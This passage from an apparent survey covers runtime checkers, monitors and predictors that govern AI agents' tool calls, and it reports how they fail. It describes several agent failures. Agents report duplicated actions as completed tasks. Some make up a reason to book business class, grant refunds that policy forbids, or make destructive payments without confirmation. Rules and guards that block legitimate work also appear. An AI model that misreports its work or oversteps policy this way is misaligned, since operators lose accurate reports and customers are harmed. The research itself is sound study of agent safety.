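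Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what agents do without such help, in simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. These are the rates at which six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action:

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | 0.5% |
| Action done, service reports an error | 8% |
| Request still in progress when the agent gives up waiting | 56% |
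| Network delivers the request twice | 74% |

In the first case, the models nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. This is better than most of the earlier evidence would suggest, although the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. In the third case, the models often checked too, but they found nothing because the request had not yet gone through.

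Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee both that an agent finishes its task when a request is lost and that it never performs the action twice. Suppose a request times out, and the agent always finishes the task within time T if the request was lost. It must then resend a lost request within T. If the request was instead delayed by more than T plus λ, the time that changes take to become visible, the agent sees the same things before resending as it would if the request were lost. It therefore resends the request, and the action happens twice.

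If the service guarantees that every request finishes within some time Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check, but few services guarantee this. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average. Using keys gave the right result in 92% of runs, in less than a minute.

Offering idempotency keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults tested, and agents used the keys in 98% of runs without a reminder. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. An agent's developer cannot add this protection alone because, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* explains, the service must record which requests it has carried out.

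A misleading check can be worse than no check. Leading models duplicated about 30% of writes when they could look the write up afterwards, but only 13% when they couldn't, because they then usually asked a human operator. When agents duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed in 90% of runs, so an operator would probably learn of a duplicate charge, for example, from the customer.

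Sah and colleagues found much worse results when a simple rule repeated failed calls automatically. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of runs when nothing went wrong. When the reply to a completed action was lost, they recovered in 21% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Adding keys to every service raised the recovery rate to 97%, with no duplicates. These results probably differ from Li's first row mostly because the automatic rule retried calls without checking whether they had already succeeded.

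In four tasks where a change had stopped halfway, such as a database update that had created only some of its tables, automatic retries never led to recovery, with or without keys. Checking the state first allowed recovery in one task. In the other three, either the check missed the unfinished work or the agent had no way to repair it.

### Effects beyond the reach of recovery

All these methods work on records that the agent, its operator or a cooperating service controls. They cannot undo effects on people, such as a disclosure, a burn or the disruption to PocketOS's customers. Idempotency keys only prevent an action from being repeated, so a mistaken refund still happens once.

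Data can be recovered only while a good copy exists, and backups can fail, as happened at a Swedish production company. Railway's 48-hour delay is long enough when a whole application stops working, but too short for a loss like the 400,000 orders in the database example, which people might not notice for weeks.

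## Can a symbolic checker stop actions that break the rules?

A symbolic checker can stop every call that breaks a written rule, as long as all calls pass through it and its record of the state is correct. It is an ordinary program between the agent and its tools that tests each proposed call against the rules and that record. Its decision doesn't depend on whether the model remembers an instruction. But somebody has to write the rules, and the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish its task.

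### How a rule blocks a call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* introduces Agent-C, which records each call an agent makes, with its inputs, its output and selected facts about the state. Developers write rules about this record in a small formal language, and Agent-C translates them into logic. Slightly simplified, its rule for the retail authentication policy from the first section is

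∀t [ read(o) at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( authenticate at t′ ∧ output(t′) = owner(o) ) ].

Whenever the agent reads an order o, it must have authenticated somebody earlier, and that person must own the order.

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera. Suppose the agent tries to read the order straight away:

1. The model proposes a call to read order #W8855135.
2. Agent-C looks up the order's owner with a read-only query supplied by the tool's developer.
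3. It adds the proposed call to the record and gives the record and the rules to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.
4. The record contains no authentication, and no later call can put one before this step. The solver finds that the conditions cannot all be true.
5. Agent-C discards the call before it runs. The model generates another, such as a lookup of the customer's ID by email address.
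6. The lookup returns an ID that matches the order's owner, so the original call now passes.

The solver checks only whether some continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. This accommodates rules that the agent can only satisfy later. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, opening a file must not immediately count as a violation.

How the model tries again depends on Agent-C's access to it. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind the text to the tool's name and continue from there. With a commercial model, it has to request a whole new call. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the agent an error message.

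### What 100% conformance means

Over ordinary and adversarial τ-bench tasks together, Agent-C raised the share of runs that obeyed every rule from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These are the results for the ordinary tasks, in percent:

| Model | Tasks | Obeyed every rule without Agent-C | Completed within the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules with Agent-C |
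|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

In the study, a task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tasks that the unchecked agent finished by breaking a rule, which would have counted as successes in an ordinary test.

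In the adversarial tasks, a customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 granted it in 29% of the retail runs and 12% of the airline runs without Agent-C, and in none with it. There were only 17 such tasks for each business.

The 100% figure refers to the formal rules as written, which can be looser than the shop's policy. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule printed in the paper accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless another safeguard makes those checks, an agent could satisfy the rule and still break the policy.

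A checker can apply its formal rules correctly and still miss violations of the written policy. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for τ²-Bench in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that their checker applies such rules correctly. Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the checker and none with it. A language model that judged the same runs against the plain-English policy flagged 9.7% of runs without the checker and 6.5% with it. An audit found that some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements missing from the formal rules or confirmations that the system had recorded wrongly.

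The checker also lowered task success here, from 72.7% to 68.9%, when the agent learned only that its call had not run. When the refusal message included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not clearly different from the rate without a checker.

### Deriving rules from a manual

Companies write their procedures for people, and translating these procedures into logic by hand is slow. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. One language model translates the manual into formal rules. A second invents sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program checks whether the rules classify each run the same way, and a third model resolves disagreements. If the rules and labels agree at the end, that is some evidence that the rules are right, but the models could have misread the manual in the same way.

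In the paper's example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance of a trip before booking it. For a route from x to y, the rule is

¬(book_train(x, y) ∨ book_flight(x, y)) W check_distance(x, y),

where W means "weak until": the agent may not book the route until it has checked the distance, and may never book it if it never checks. Each route has its own record, so checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

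An agent could satisfy this rule by checking the distance and stopping, so MENTOR also tracks duties, such as eventually making the booking. It treats the task as a game between the agent and an environment whose replies the agent can't control. For each position in the game, it computes in advance which calls would make a compliant ending impossible and which would bring the agent closer to one. When it blocks a call, it quotes the relevant part of the manual and suggests a permitted call. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is unfulfilled, up to a limit on the number of calls.

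The same manual allows business class only under certain conditions, including an urgent reason for the trip. Agents without the shield often made up a reason and tried to book business class. MENTOR accepts a reason only if the user gave it, so an agent can't establish a precondition just by asserting it.

These are the shares of tasks that two commercial models completed correctly in all five attempts, in percent:

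| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Each domain has only 43 to 57 tasks, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Even with a shield, both models failed at least one attempt on most of the retail tasks.

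Errors can re-enter in two places, the first of which is the translation of the rules. When Claude Sonnet wrote the rules instead of Claude Opus 5, the share of Operations tasks that a Qwen3 agent got right in all three attempts fell from 64% to 34%. The change did not reduce performance on the retail tasks.

The second is a language model that labels text while the agent works. The logic can't process a sentence such as "the cities are 700 km apart", so this model converts it into a label such as "500 km or more". With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the Qwen3 agent got 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks right in all three attempts. With each of five open models not specially trained for labelling, it got between 2 and 7%. Without any shield, it got 33% right in all five attempts, a harder standard, so a checker that applies good rules to wrong labels can be worse than no checker. A small open model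 trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised the shielded agent's rate to 68%.

### Simpler rule engines and robots

Many checkers don't use a solver. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money (trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (condition), the system asks the user to approve the transfer (response). Other responses are to stop, to take a preset action, or to have the model reconsider.

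The same format works for robots. The researchers wrote rules for a simulated household robot and tested them on SafeAgentBench, whose tasks include dangerous requests such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the robot carried out 79% of the dangerous requests in the hazard category with the highest rate, out of ten. With the rules, it carried out none of the dangerous requests, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.

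The researchers wrote these rules after reading descriptions of the hazards, so the result shows that enforcement works for known dangers. OpenAI's o1 also wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the scenarios, and they caught only 71% of the dangers in the rest. In eight simulated driving scenarios, hand-written rules prevented every traffic violation, while o1's rules prevented five.

The pouring rule lists the objects that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. This protects a laptop that nobody thought to mention, but the robot will also refuse to pour onto harmless objects missing from the list. The checker takes object names from the robot's plan, whereas a real robot would first have to recognise the laptop.

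Rule engines also differ in what information they receive. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that the code generated by ToolGuard, which Rabinovich and colleagues used to find near misses, receives no chat history. It therefore can't check requirements about the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a change.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, whose rules can use information from the conversation. Its airline rules depend partly on the reason a customer gives for cancelling. According to *PolicyGuard*, these rules find the reason by searching for keywords, so unusual phrasing could make them fail. The retail rules mostly avoid this problem because they depend on facts in the system, such as an order's status.

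Comparisons between these systems need caution because the developers of one system usually write the rules for its rivals. In the Agent-C experiments, Qwen3-32B obeyed every rule in 38% of ordinary retail runs without a checker, 84% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The paper reports that AgentSpec could not ensure that agents authenticated customers first. But Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec rules that depended on earlier calls, and one correctly blocked a software installation until the agent had made a required check. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers wrote the rules.

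### Missing and mistranslated rules

A rule translated from a written policy can look right and still make an agent useless. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn company policies into rules and counted the defects. Before any repairs, 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not work as written. The last row of the table below comes from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), in which a model's airline rules passed 32 of 33 test cases.

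| Policy | What the model produced | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the customer before any action | a block on all tools until authentication, including the two that authenticate | no conversation can get anywhere |
| Obtain confirmation before changes | a confirmation requirement that also covered eight read-only tools | the customer must approve a check of a flight's status |
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue | refuses nearly every legitimate request |
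| Do not accept travel certificates for flight changes | no rule | the forbidden payment goes through |

A program can find the first two errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools. The third is harder to spot because the rule can run but has the wrong meaning. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying old runs. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Replay can't find the fourth error this way, because a missing rule never blocks anything.

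A rule's form determines what happens when a fact is missing. "Allow the call only if the customer has confirmed" blocks the call when there is no record of a confirmation, but "Block the call if the recipient is unknown" lets the call through when the checker can't find a recipient. In one set of tests, a rule of the second kind never took effect because it looked for the recipient under a name the tool didn't use. Attackers got a harmful call through in 15 of 105 cases. A corrected rule stopped all 15, but it was so broad that success on ordinary tasks fell from 57% to 14%.

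The repaired rules reduced forbidden calls from 66% to 3% of the agent's changes in airline tasks and from 31% to 7% in retail tasks, as judged against a separate set of reference rules.

Preconditions that nobody wrote down are a more basic problem, as they were for SIMMER's simulated kitchen. The checker by Sankar and colleagues refuses every action that no rule expressly permits. This blocks kinds of action that nobody anticipated, but it doesn't help when a permitted action has a precondition that nobody anticipated. In the database example, a rule might permit the agent to drop the old table once it has confirmed that the copy matches. If another program still reads from the old table and no rule covers this, the checker will approve the drop and that program will fail.

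Incomplete rules can still prevent a lot of harm. The hypothetical agent in the fourth section caused about five permanent losses a year. If a checker caught 71% of the actions behind them, about one and a half losses a year would remain. The reduction could be smaller, because people may also be less prepared to reverse the damage from hazards they didn't foresee when writing the rules.

### Commands with hidden effects

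Rules work best on tools with a narrow purpose. A tool called "cancel order" has one main effect, and a rule can list its preconditions. A shell, the command line that coding agents use, can delete a file, send a message or start another program that does either. The text of a command may not reveal its effect, as with the `$HOME` deletions. In the PocketOS case, a rule attached to a "delete volume" tool would not have run, because the agent used the command line instead.

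A checker can refuse any command whose effects it can't determine. Sankar and colleagues' checker did this in tests where attackers tried to make agents do harm, and 13% of the calls it stopped were to tools whose effects it couldn't determine. Refusing such commands is reasonable for a customer-service agent, which has little need for a shell, but it would make a coding agent nearly useless.

A checker can also inspect the agent's code before it runs. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions and wrote rules that searched its programs for signs of danger, such as a delete command or an address outside an approved list. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, but the researchers judged 58 of those harmless. Many of the programs that passed were also harmless, because the agent hadn't followed the risky instruction. However, a search for known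 patterns can miss a deletion inside a script that a command starts.

Enforcing the rule where the action takes effect is often safer. Read-only database access and Railway's deletion delay both work this way, and neither depends on understanding the command. They are also less precise, because a database permission usually can't express a condition such as "only after verifying the copy".

### When the state changes after the check

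A precondition can be true when the checker tests it but false by the time the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Agent-C's guarantee holds only if no other process changes the state between the check and the action, which is rarely true of a busy shop or a shared folder.

The simplest remedy is to check later. An agent may rely on something it read many steps ago, but a checker can query the state again just before the call, at little cost. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random at a rate of λ. The chance of at least one during a gap of length d is

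1 − e^(−λd).

With one relevant change an hour, the risk is about 8% for a five-minute gap and about one in 72,000 for a gap of a twentieth of a second. A fresh query therefore removes nearly all the risk from changes that happen by chance, but it offers less protection against an attacker who can time the change.

Approvals can go out of date too. In the system by Sankar and colleagues, a customer's confirmation applies to one exact action and becomes invalid if the relevant data changes. The checker also reserves a single-use action before running it, so the agent can't repeat a payment while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

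Only an atomic operation, which performs the check and the change as one indivisible step, closes the gap completely. In the database example, a single transaction could lock `orders` against new writes, compare the two tables, and drop the original only if they match. No order could then arrive between the comparison and the drop. The database has to support this, and many outside services offer no equivalent.

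*Mind the Gap* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents by fusing tools that normally run in sequence, which leaves less time for the state to change between them. It also tests rewritten prompts and a monitor for state changes. Together, the three defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

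Fusing tools can't fix every case, because conditions can also change within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. The agent chooses a button from its view of the page, but the page can change before the agent clicks, so the click does something else. A robot has the same problem when a child walks up to the table after the robot's last camera image, and a software transaction can't stop people from moving around the room.

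### What happens after a refusal

Blocking a call prevents the immediate harm, but the agent may then get stuck. In one test by Anand and colleagues, AgentSpec blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without telling the agent what to do instead. In five of the 20 runs, the agent never booked a flight, although economy class was available and allowed.

Guidance can make a large difference. When the same automated process wrote the rules for both systems, a Qwen3 agent completed 19% of the Operations tasks in all five attempts with AgentSpec and 58% with MENTOR, compared with 28% with no checker. The stronger Qwen3.6 did slightly better with AgentSpec (77%) than with MENTOR (70%), so some models seem able to work out what to do after a refusal without guidance.

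Very small models may not follow advice. Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, often repeated a call after it was blocked. For open models like this one, MENTOR can instead intervene while the model writes the call. It sets the probability of tool names that would lead to a violation to zero and raises the probability of useful ones. This raised Llama's score on the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks from 9% to 42%.

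Sankar and colleagues found that naming the broken rule reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose only from 5.5% to 9.1%. A low share isn't necessarily bad, because many of the refused actions should never be carried out.

A checker can also look for a permitted version of a refused call. The same researchers replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, and their program found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the alternatives during the experiment, so their effect on task success is unknown. The customer may also not want the alternative. Someone who asked for a refund to a different account might prefer to keep the item,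 so the agent should ask before making the substitute call.

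## Can a learned model judge whether an action is feasible?

A learned model can often estimate whether an action will succeed, but the estimates get much worse on unfamiliar tasks, and an action can succeed without being safe. These models are useful where nobody can write a rule. For example, a model can learn from thousands of a robot's attempts to estimate whether its gripper can lift a particular cup from its current angle, which nobody can determine from a list of conditions.

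### SayCan

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, made the idea well known with SayCan, a system for kitchen robots. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Given an instruction i and the current state s, SayCan picks the skill π with the highest value of

p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π).

Here p(ℓ_π | i) is the language model's probability that the description ℓ_π is the right next step, and p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot would complete the skill from state s. The robot carries out the chosen skill, adds it to the list of steps, and repeats the calculation until the best next step is "done".

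The feasibility estimate comes from reinforcement learning. An attempt at a skill earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected reward from a state is the probability that the skill will succeed from that state.

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. With invented figures, the choice between two skills might look like this:

| Skill | Right next step | Can succeed now | Product |
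|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

With the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge before finding one. With the feasibility estimate, it looks for a sponge first. Once it has found one, the estimated chance of picking it up rises, and the robot chooses that skill. The robot does the steps in the right order even though nobody wrote down a precondition.

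Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when the language model chose alone. The gain was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, where the rate rose from 18% to 64%. Wrong feasibility estimates still caused 35% of SayCan's errors. In a real kitchen the plans were nearly as good (81% correct), but the robot completed only 60% of the tasks, compared with 74% in the mock kitchen.

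### Feasible does not mean safe or permitted

SayCan's formula treats a failed skill as making no progress, so failing to grab a sponge and dropping a glass count the same. It also doesn't account for harm caused by a successful action. If a user asks for hot soup and the soup is in a steel bowl, "put the bowl in the microwave" could score 0.7 for usefulness and, because the robot can do it easily, 0.95 for feasibility.

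A model trained on which calls succeed also doesn't learn whether the task's rules allow an action. In the database example, dropping `orders` succeeds whether or not the copy is complete, so the model would give the drop a score near 1. In the notation of the first section, it estimates only whether the environment's γ has a value. It can therefore prevent immediate failures, which matters for a robot that might break something in a failed attempt. To prevent latent failures, it would need training data with labels for the harm or the broken rule.

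### Learning preconditions from examples

A model can also write out the preconditions it has learned, so that people can read them and a program can enforce them. Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues (2023), in *Code Models Are Zero-Shot Precondition Reasoners*, turned recorded demonstrations into Python programs in which each action was a function call. A code model then proposed conditions for each function, for example that the user must have named a city before the agent searches for restaurants. The researchers tested each condition by running every demonstration, discarded any that a demonstration violated, and kept the strictest of the rest.

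This method correctly inferred that the user must agree before the agent buys a bus ticket. Demonstrations can therefore teach permission as well as feasibility, provided that the people in them always asked. But the strictest condition may reflect a coincidence in the demonstrations. In the restaurant demonstrations, the agent answered customers' questions only after a successful search, so the method required one. That rule would have blocked an answer in 43% of the situations where answering was allowed.

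In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, the method learned preconditions from 12 demonstrations. When a ReAct agent proposed an action that broke a learned precondition, it had to try again. The share of its actions that respected the true preconditions rose from 81% to 96%, but its success rate rose only from 44% to 48%. If every attempt broke a learned precondition, the agent went ahead with its original choice. That default is harmless in a simulator, but an agent about to delete something should stop instead.

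Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had language models infer preconditions, effects and a risk label for 100 invented office tools. The table shows average accuracy across models. The scores for preconditions and effects are F1 scores, which combine how many of the listed items are right with how many of the right items are listed:

| Evidence about the tool | Preconditions | Effects | Risk label correct |
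|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% |
| Name, description and input format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% |
| The same, plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

The near-perfect precondition scores probably reflect easy preconditions. Many of these preconditions are that the agent has the data the call needs, such as an event's identifier when updating the event, and the input format already lists that data. The input format would not show that an airline forbids cancelling a certain fare. The models also gave about a third of the tools the wrong risk label, which is a serious weakness if the label determines how carefully an agent proceeds.

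Adding records of earlier runs to the documentation improved the effects. For example, the documentation for a calendar search mentioned a list of events, but the records showed that the search supplied the event identifier the next tool needed. With both sources, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 on effects.

Babu and Iyer then used these inferred contracts to show agents only the tool they needed next. Across four models and 102 tasks, success rose from 77.5% with all 100 tools visible to 98.0%, close to the 99.0% achieved with hand-written contracts. However, even with every tool visible, agents took only about three premature actions per hundred tasks. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer wrong tool choices, which fell from 1.46 to 0.02 per task. The records came mostly from successful runs, which cannot show what happens when a precondition is false.

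Running a tool is a more direct way to learn its effects. Kovalenko and Redchych identified which of CAREFUL-BENCH's tools change something by running each one in a simulator and comparing the state before and after. This method requires a copy of the system that can be changed safely, because it isn't safe to repeatedly call a live payment service, for example, to find out what it does.

### Teaching the agent to check

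The agent itself can also learn from examples of careful behaviour. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on 5,976 correct runs of simulated office tasks and about 15,000 public examples of tool use. In the office runs, the agent always read a record before changing it and asked before doing anything it could not undo.

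| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar kinds of office task | 53% | 99% |
| Success on office tasks with new kinds of request and extra tools | 52% | 82% |
| Success in an unfamiliar online shop | 74% | 83% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks | 7 | 24 |

Training nearly eliminated destructive calls without confirmation on the familiar office tasks, where the untrained model had made 94, but more than tripled them in the shop. When customers asked to buy an item, the trained agents paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, depending on the version. The researchers attribute this to the agents having tied the habit of asking to the names of familiar tools rather than to what the tools do. Adding effect labels to the tool descriptions and varying some of the names reduced the calls only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. A version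 trained to decline when none of its tools fitted the request made 64 unconfirmed destructive calls.

This is the closest work so far to the training experiment proposed in the third section, although it had the model imitate correct runs instead of changing its rewards. Larger models may generalise better. For small ones, avoiding errors with familiar tools is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with new ones.

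### Predicting what a computer action will do

A world model predicts the state an action will lead to. In *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to list a cooking action's preconditions and another to list its effects. GPT-4 then compared the preconditions with a written description of the kitchen. The two models were trained on more than 2,000 plans that GPT-4 had written, so they learned what is generally true of cooking rather than the state of any actual kitchen.

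*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that an agent can use a world model to compare several possible actions or to screen one it has already proposed. *R-WoM* (2025) compares actions by looking several steps ahead for each one, because many actions on a computer are hard to undo. *WebGuard* (2025) screens actions by having a model predict what a click will do and then label the click as safe, low risk or high risk. *SafePred* (2026) also screens actions, and reports that open models without special training often mistook reasonable exploration for a high risk, while a small model trained on a stronger model's predictions did better.

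Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such predictions change what agents do. Four agents each worked without a predictor, with one they could consult, and with one that checked proposed actions and could block them. The table gives scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office workflows. The safety score measures how well an agent stays within its limits on tools, resources and information.

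| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

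Enforced checks raised every agent's safety score here but used more than six times as many tokens. On the household tasks of IS-Bench, however, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose only for Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 20% to 33%. It fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash and fell slightly for the other two agents.

Optional predictions helped little, partly because agents often ignored them. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the predictor on IS-Bench. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) had already given agents a simulator to try out irreversible options, such as breaking down a door or crawling through a vent to escape a room. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, agents either seldom used the simulator or misread its output, and requiring them to use it did not consistently help.

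Several predictors caught far fewer of the risky actions when they had to forecast beyond the next step, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Most actions are safe, so a predictor can miss many risks and still be right most of the time.

In one experiment, every prediction given to Qwen3.5-27B was reversed. The model's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real predictions, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that does little has few chances to break rules, so some of the benefit of an enforced predictor may come from blocking actions in general rather than from predicting correctly. Developers should therefore compare any such guard with one that blocks the same number of actions at random.

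### Failure predictors for robots

A second, much smaller model can predict a vision-language-action model's failures from the larger model's internal activity as it works. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes one such predictor, VLA-TuG. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues trained it on runs labelled as successes or failures, using only the part of each failed run before the failure. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes no later than the failure.

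The table shows the share of failures that VLA-TuG caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm unrelated to the outcome would score about 20%.

| What was unfamiliar | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks, in simulation | 68% | 40% |
| Combinations of skill and object, in simulation | 67% | 47% |
| A whole skill, in simulation | 68% | 39% |
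| A task on a real robot | 48% | 26% |

VLA-TuG beat most rival methods on unfamiliar tasks, but on the real robot it was only a little better than chance.

Calibration also becomes less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. A common approach, used in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), is to set the alarm's threshold so that no more than a chosen share of successful runs will trigger it. This doesn't limit missed failures, so an alarm that never went off would meet the requirement. Podolinsky and colleagues chose thresholds that limit both false alarms and missed failures, with 90% confidence. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the target, their method reported that no threshold could meet both limits, which is useful to learn before deployment. In the remaining runs, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in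 40 to 86% of these remaining runs, and the missed-failure limit held in 57 to 90%.

The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to relax this assumption by training and calibrating failure detectors on deliberately altered scenes.

Like SayCan, these predictors are limited to forecasting whether the robot will fail at its task. If the task is to place a knife beside a child, doing so neatly counts as success. Predictors of consequences would need a different kind of test. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) point out that the usual measures of robot world models, such as image clarity and task success, don't show whether a model correctly predicts the results of alternative actions.

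### What an alarm is worth

Even a good predictor produces mostly false alarms when infeasible calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 10 are infeasible because a precondition is false. A predictor that detects 90% of the infeasible calls and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others will flag 9 infeasible calls and about 50 feasible ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
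| Infeasible calls | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Feasible calls | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 9 of about 59 alarms, or 15%, are correct. In general, if a share q of calls is infeasible, the predictor detects a share D of them, and it raises false alarms on a share F of the rest, then

P(infeasible | alarm) = qD / (qD + (1 − q)F).

If half the calls were infeasible, the same predictor's alarms would be right 95% of the time. Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to guarantee that at least 58 to 71% of alarms are correct on familiar tasks, but an operator whose robots fail less often than theirs would get a lower figure.

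The one missed call usually matters more than the 50 false alarms. A false alarm causes an extra lookup or a short delay, but a miss causes a permanent loss if the environment accepts the call and nobody can reverse it. An agent making 200 such calls a week would let one bad call through about every five weeks.

The alarm's threshold should therefore depend on the action. Suppose each alarm takes one minute to investigate. Investigating the alarms from the predictor above then takes about 6.5 minutes for each error prevented. A more sensitive setting might detect 99% of infeasible calls but raise false alarms on 30% of the others. It would produce about 248 more alarms and prevent 0.9 more errors, which is about four and a half hours of work for each additional error prevented. That work would be worthwhile for a drop that could destroy 400,000 orders, but not for calls that the database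 rejects anyway.

The detection rate in such a calculation is hard to know in advance, because a predictor has to catch the mistakes that the agent actually makes, which looked right to the agent. *OS-Oracle* (2025) creates training examples for critics of computer-using agents by altering correct runs, for instance by moving a click to the wrong button. A critic could become very good at spotting these errors and still miss the subtler ones that agents make.

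### When does a second check add information?

The cheapest predictor is the agent's own model, prompted to check its work. Let H be everything the agent has seen and C the verdict of a critic that sees only H. For a perfect reasoner,

P(precondition holds | H, C) = P(precondition holds | H).

The critic adds no information about the state of the world. Like the planning agents' critic in the second section, it can't supply a fact that the agent never looked up. But real models aren't perfect reasoners, so a critic can still help by identifying something in H that the agent overlooked. SIMMER's foresight prompting helped in this way by naming the hazards to look for.

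A separate model may reason better or make different mistakes, but if it receives the same history as the agent, it lacks the same facts. Most of Zhao and colleagues' tests used the same model as agent and predictor. When they kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and used Gemini 3.7 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor, optional predictions still lowered the safety score, and enforced predictions still raised it but reduced the number of completed tasks.

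A separate model can add information by reading something the agent's output leaves out. VLA-TuG and the classifier of recoverable states by Shaik and Venkataraman both read a model's internal activity. Hiding some information from the separate model can also help. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) gives its verifier the screenshots and a log of the actions but hides the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway it. However, that verifier judges a run after it has finished, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

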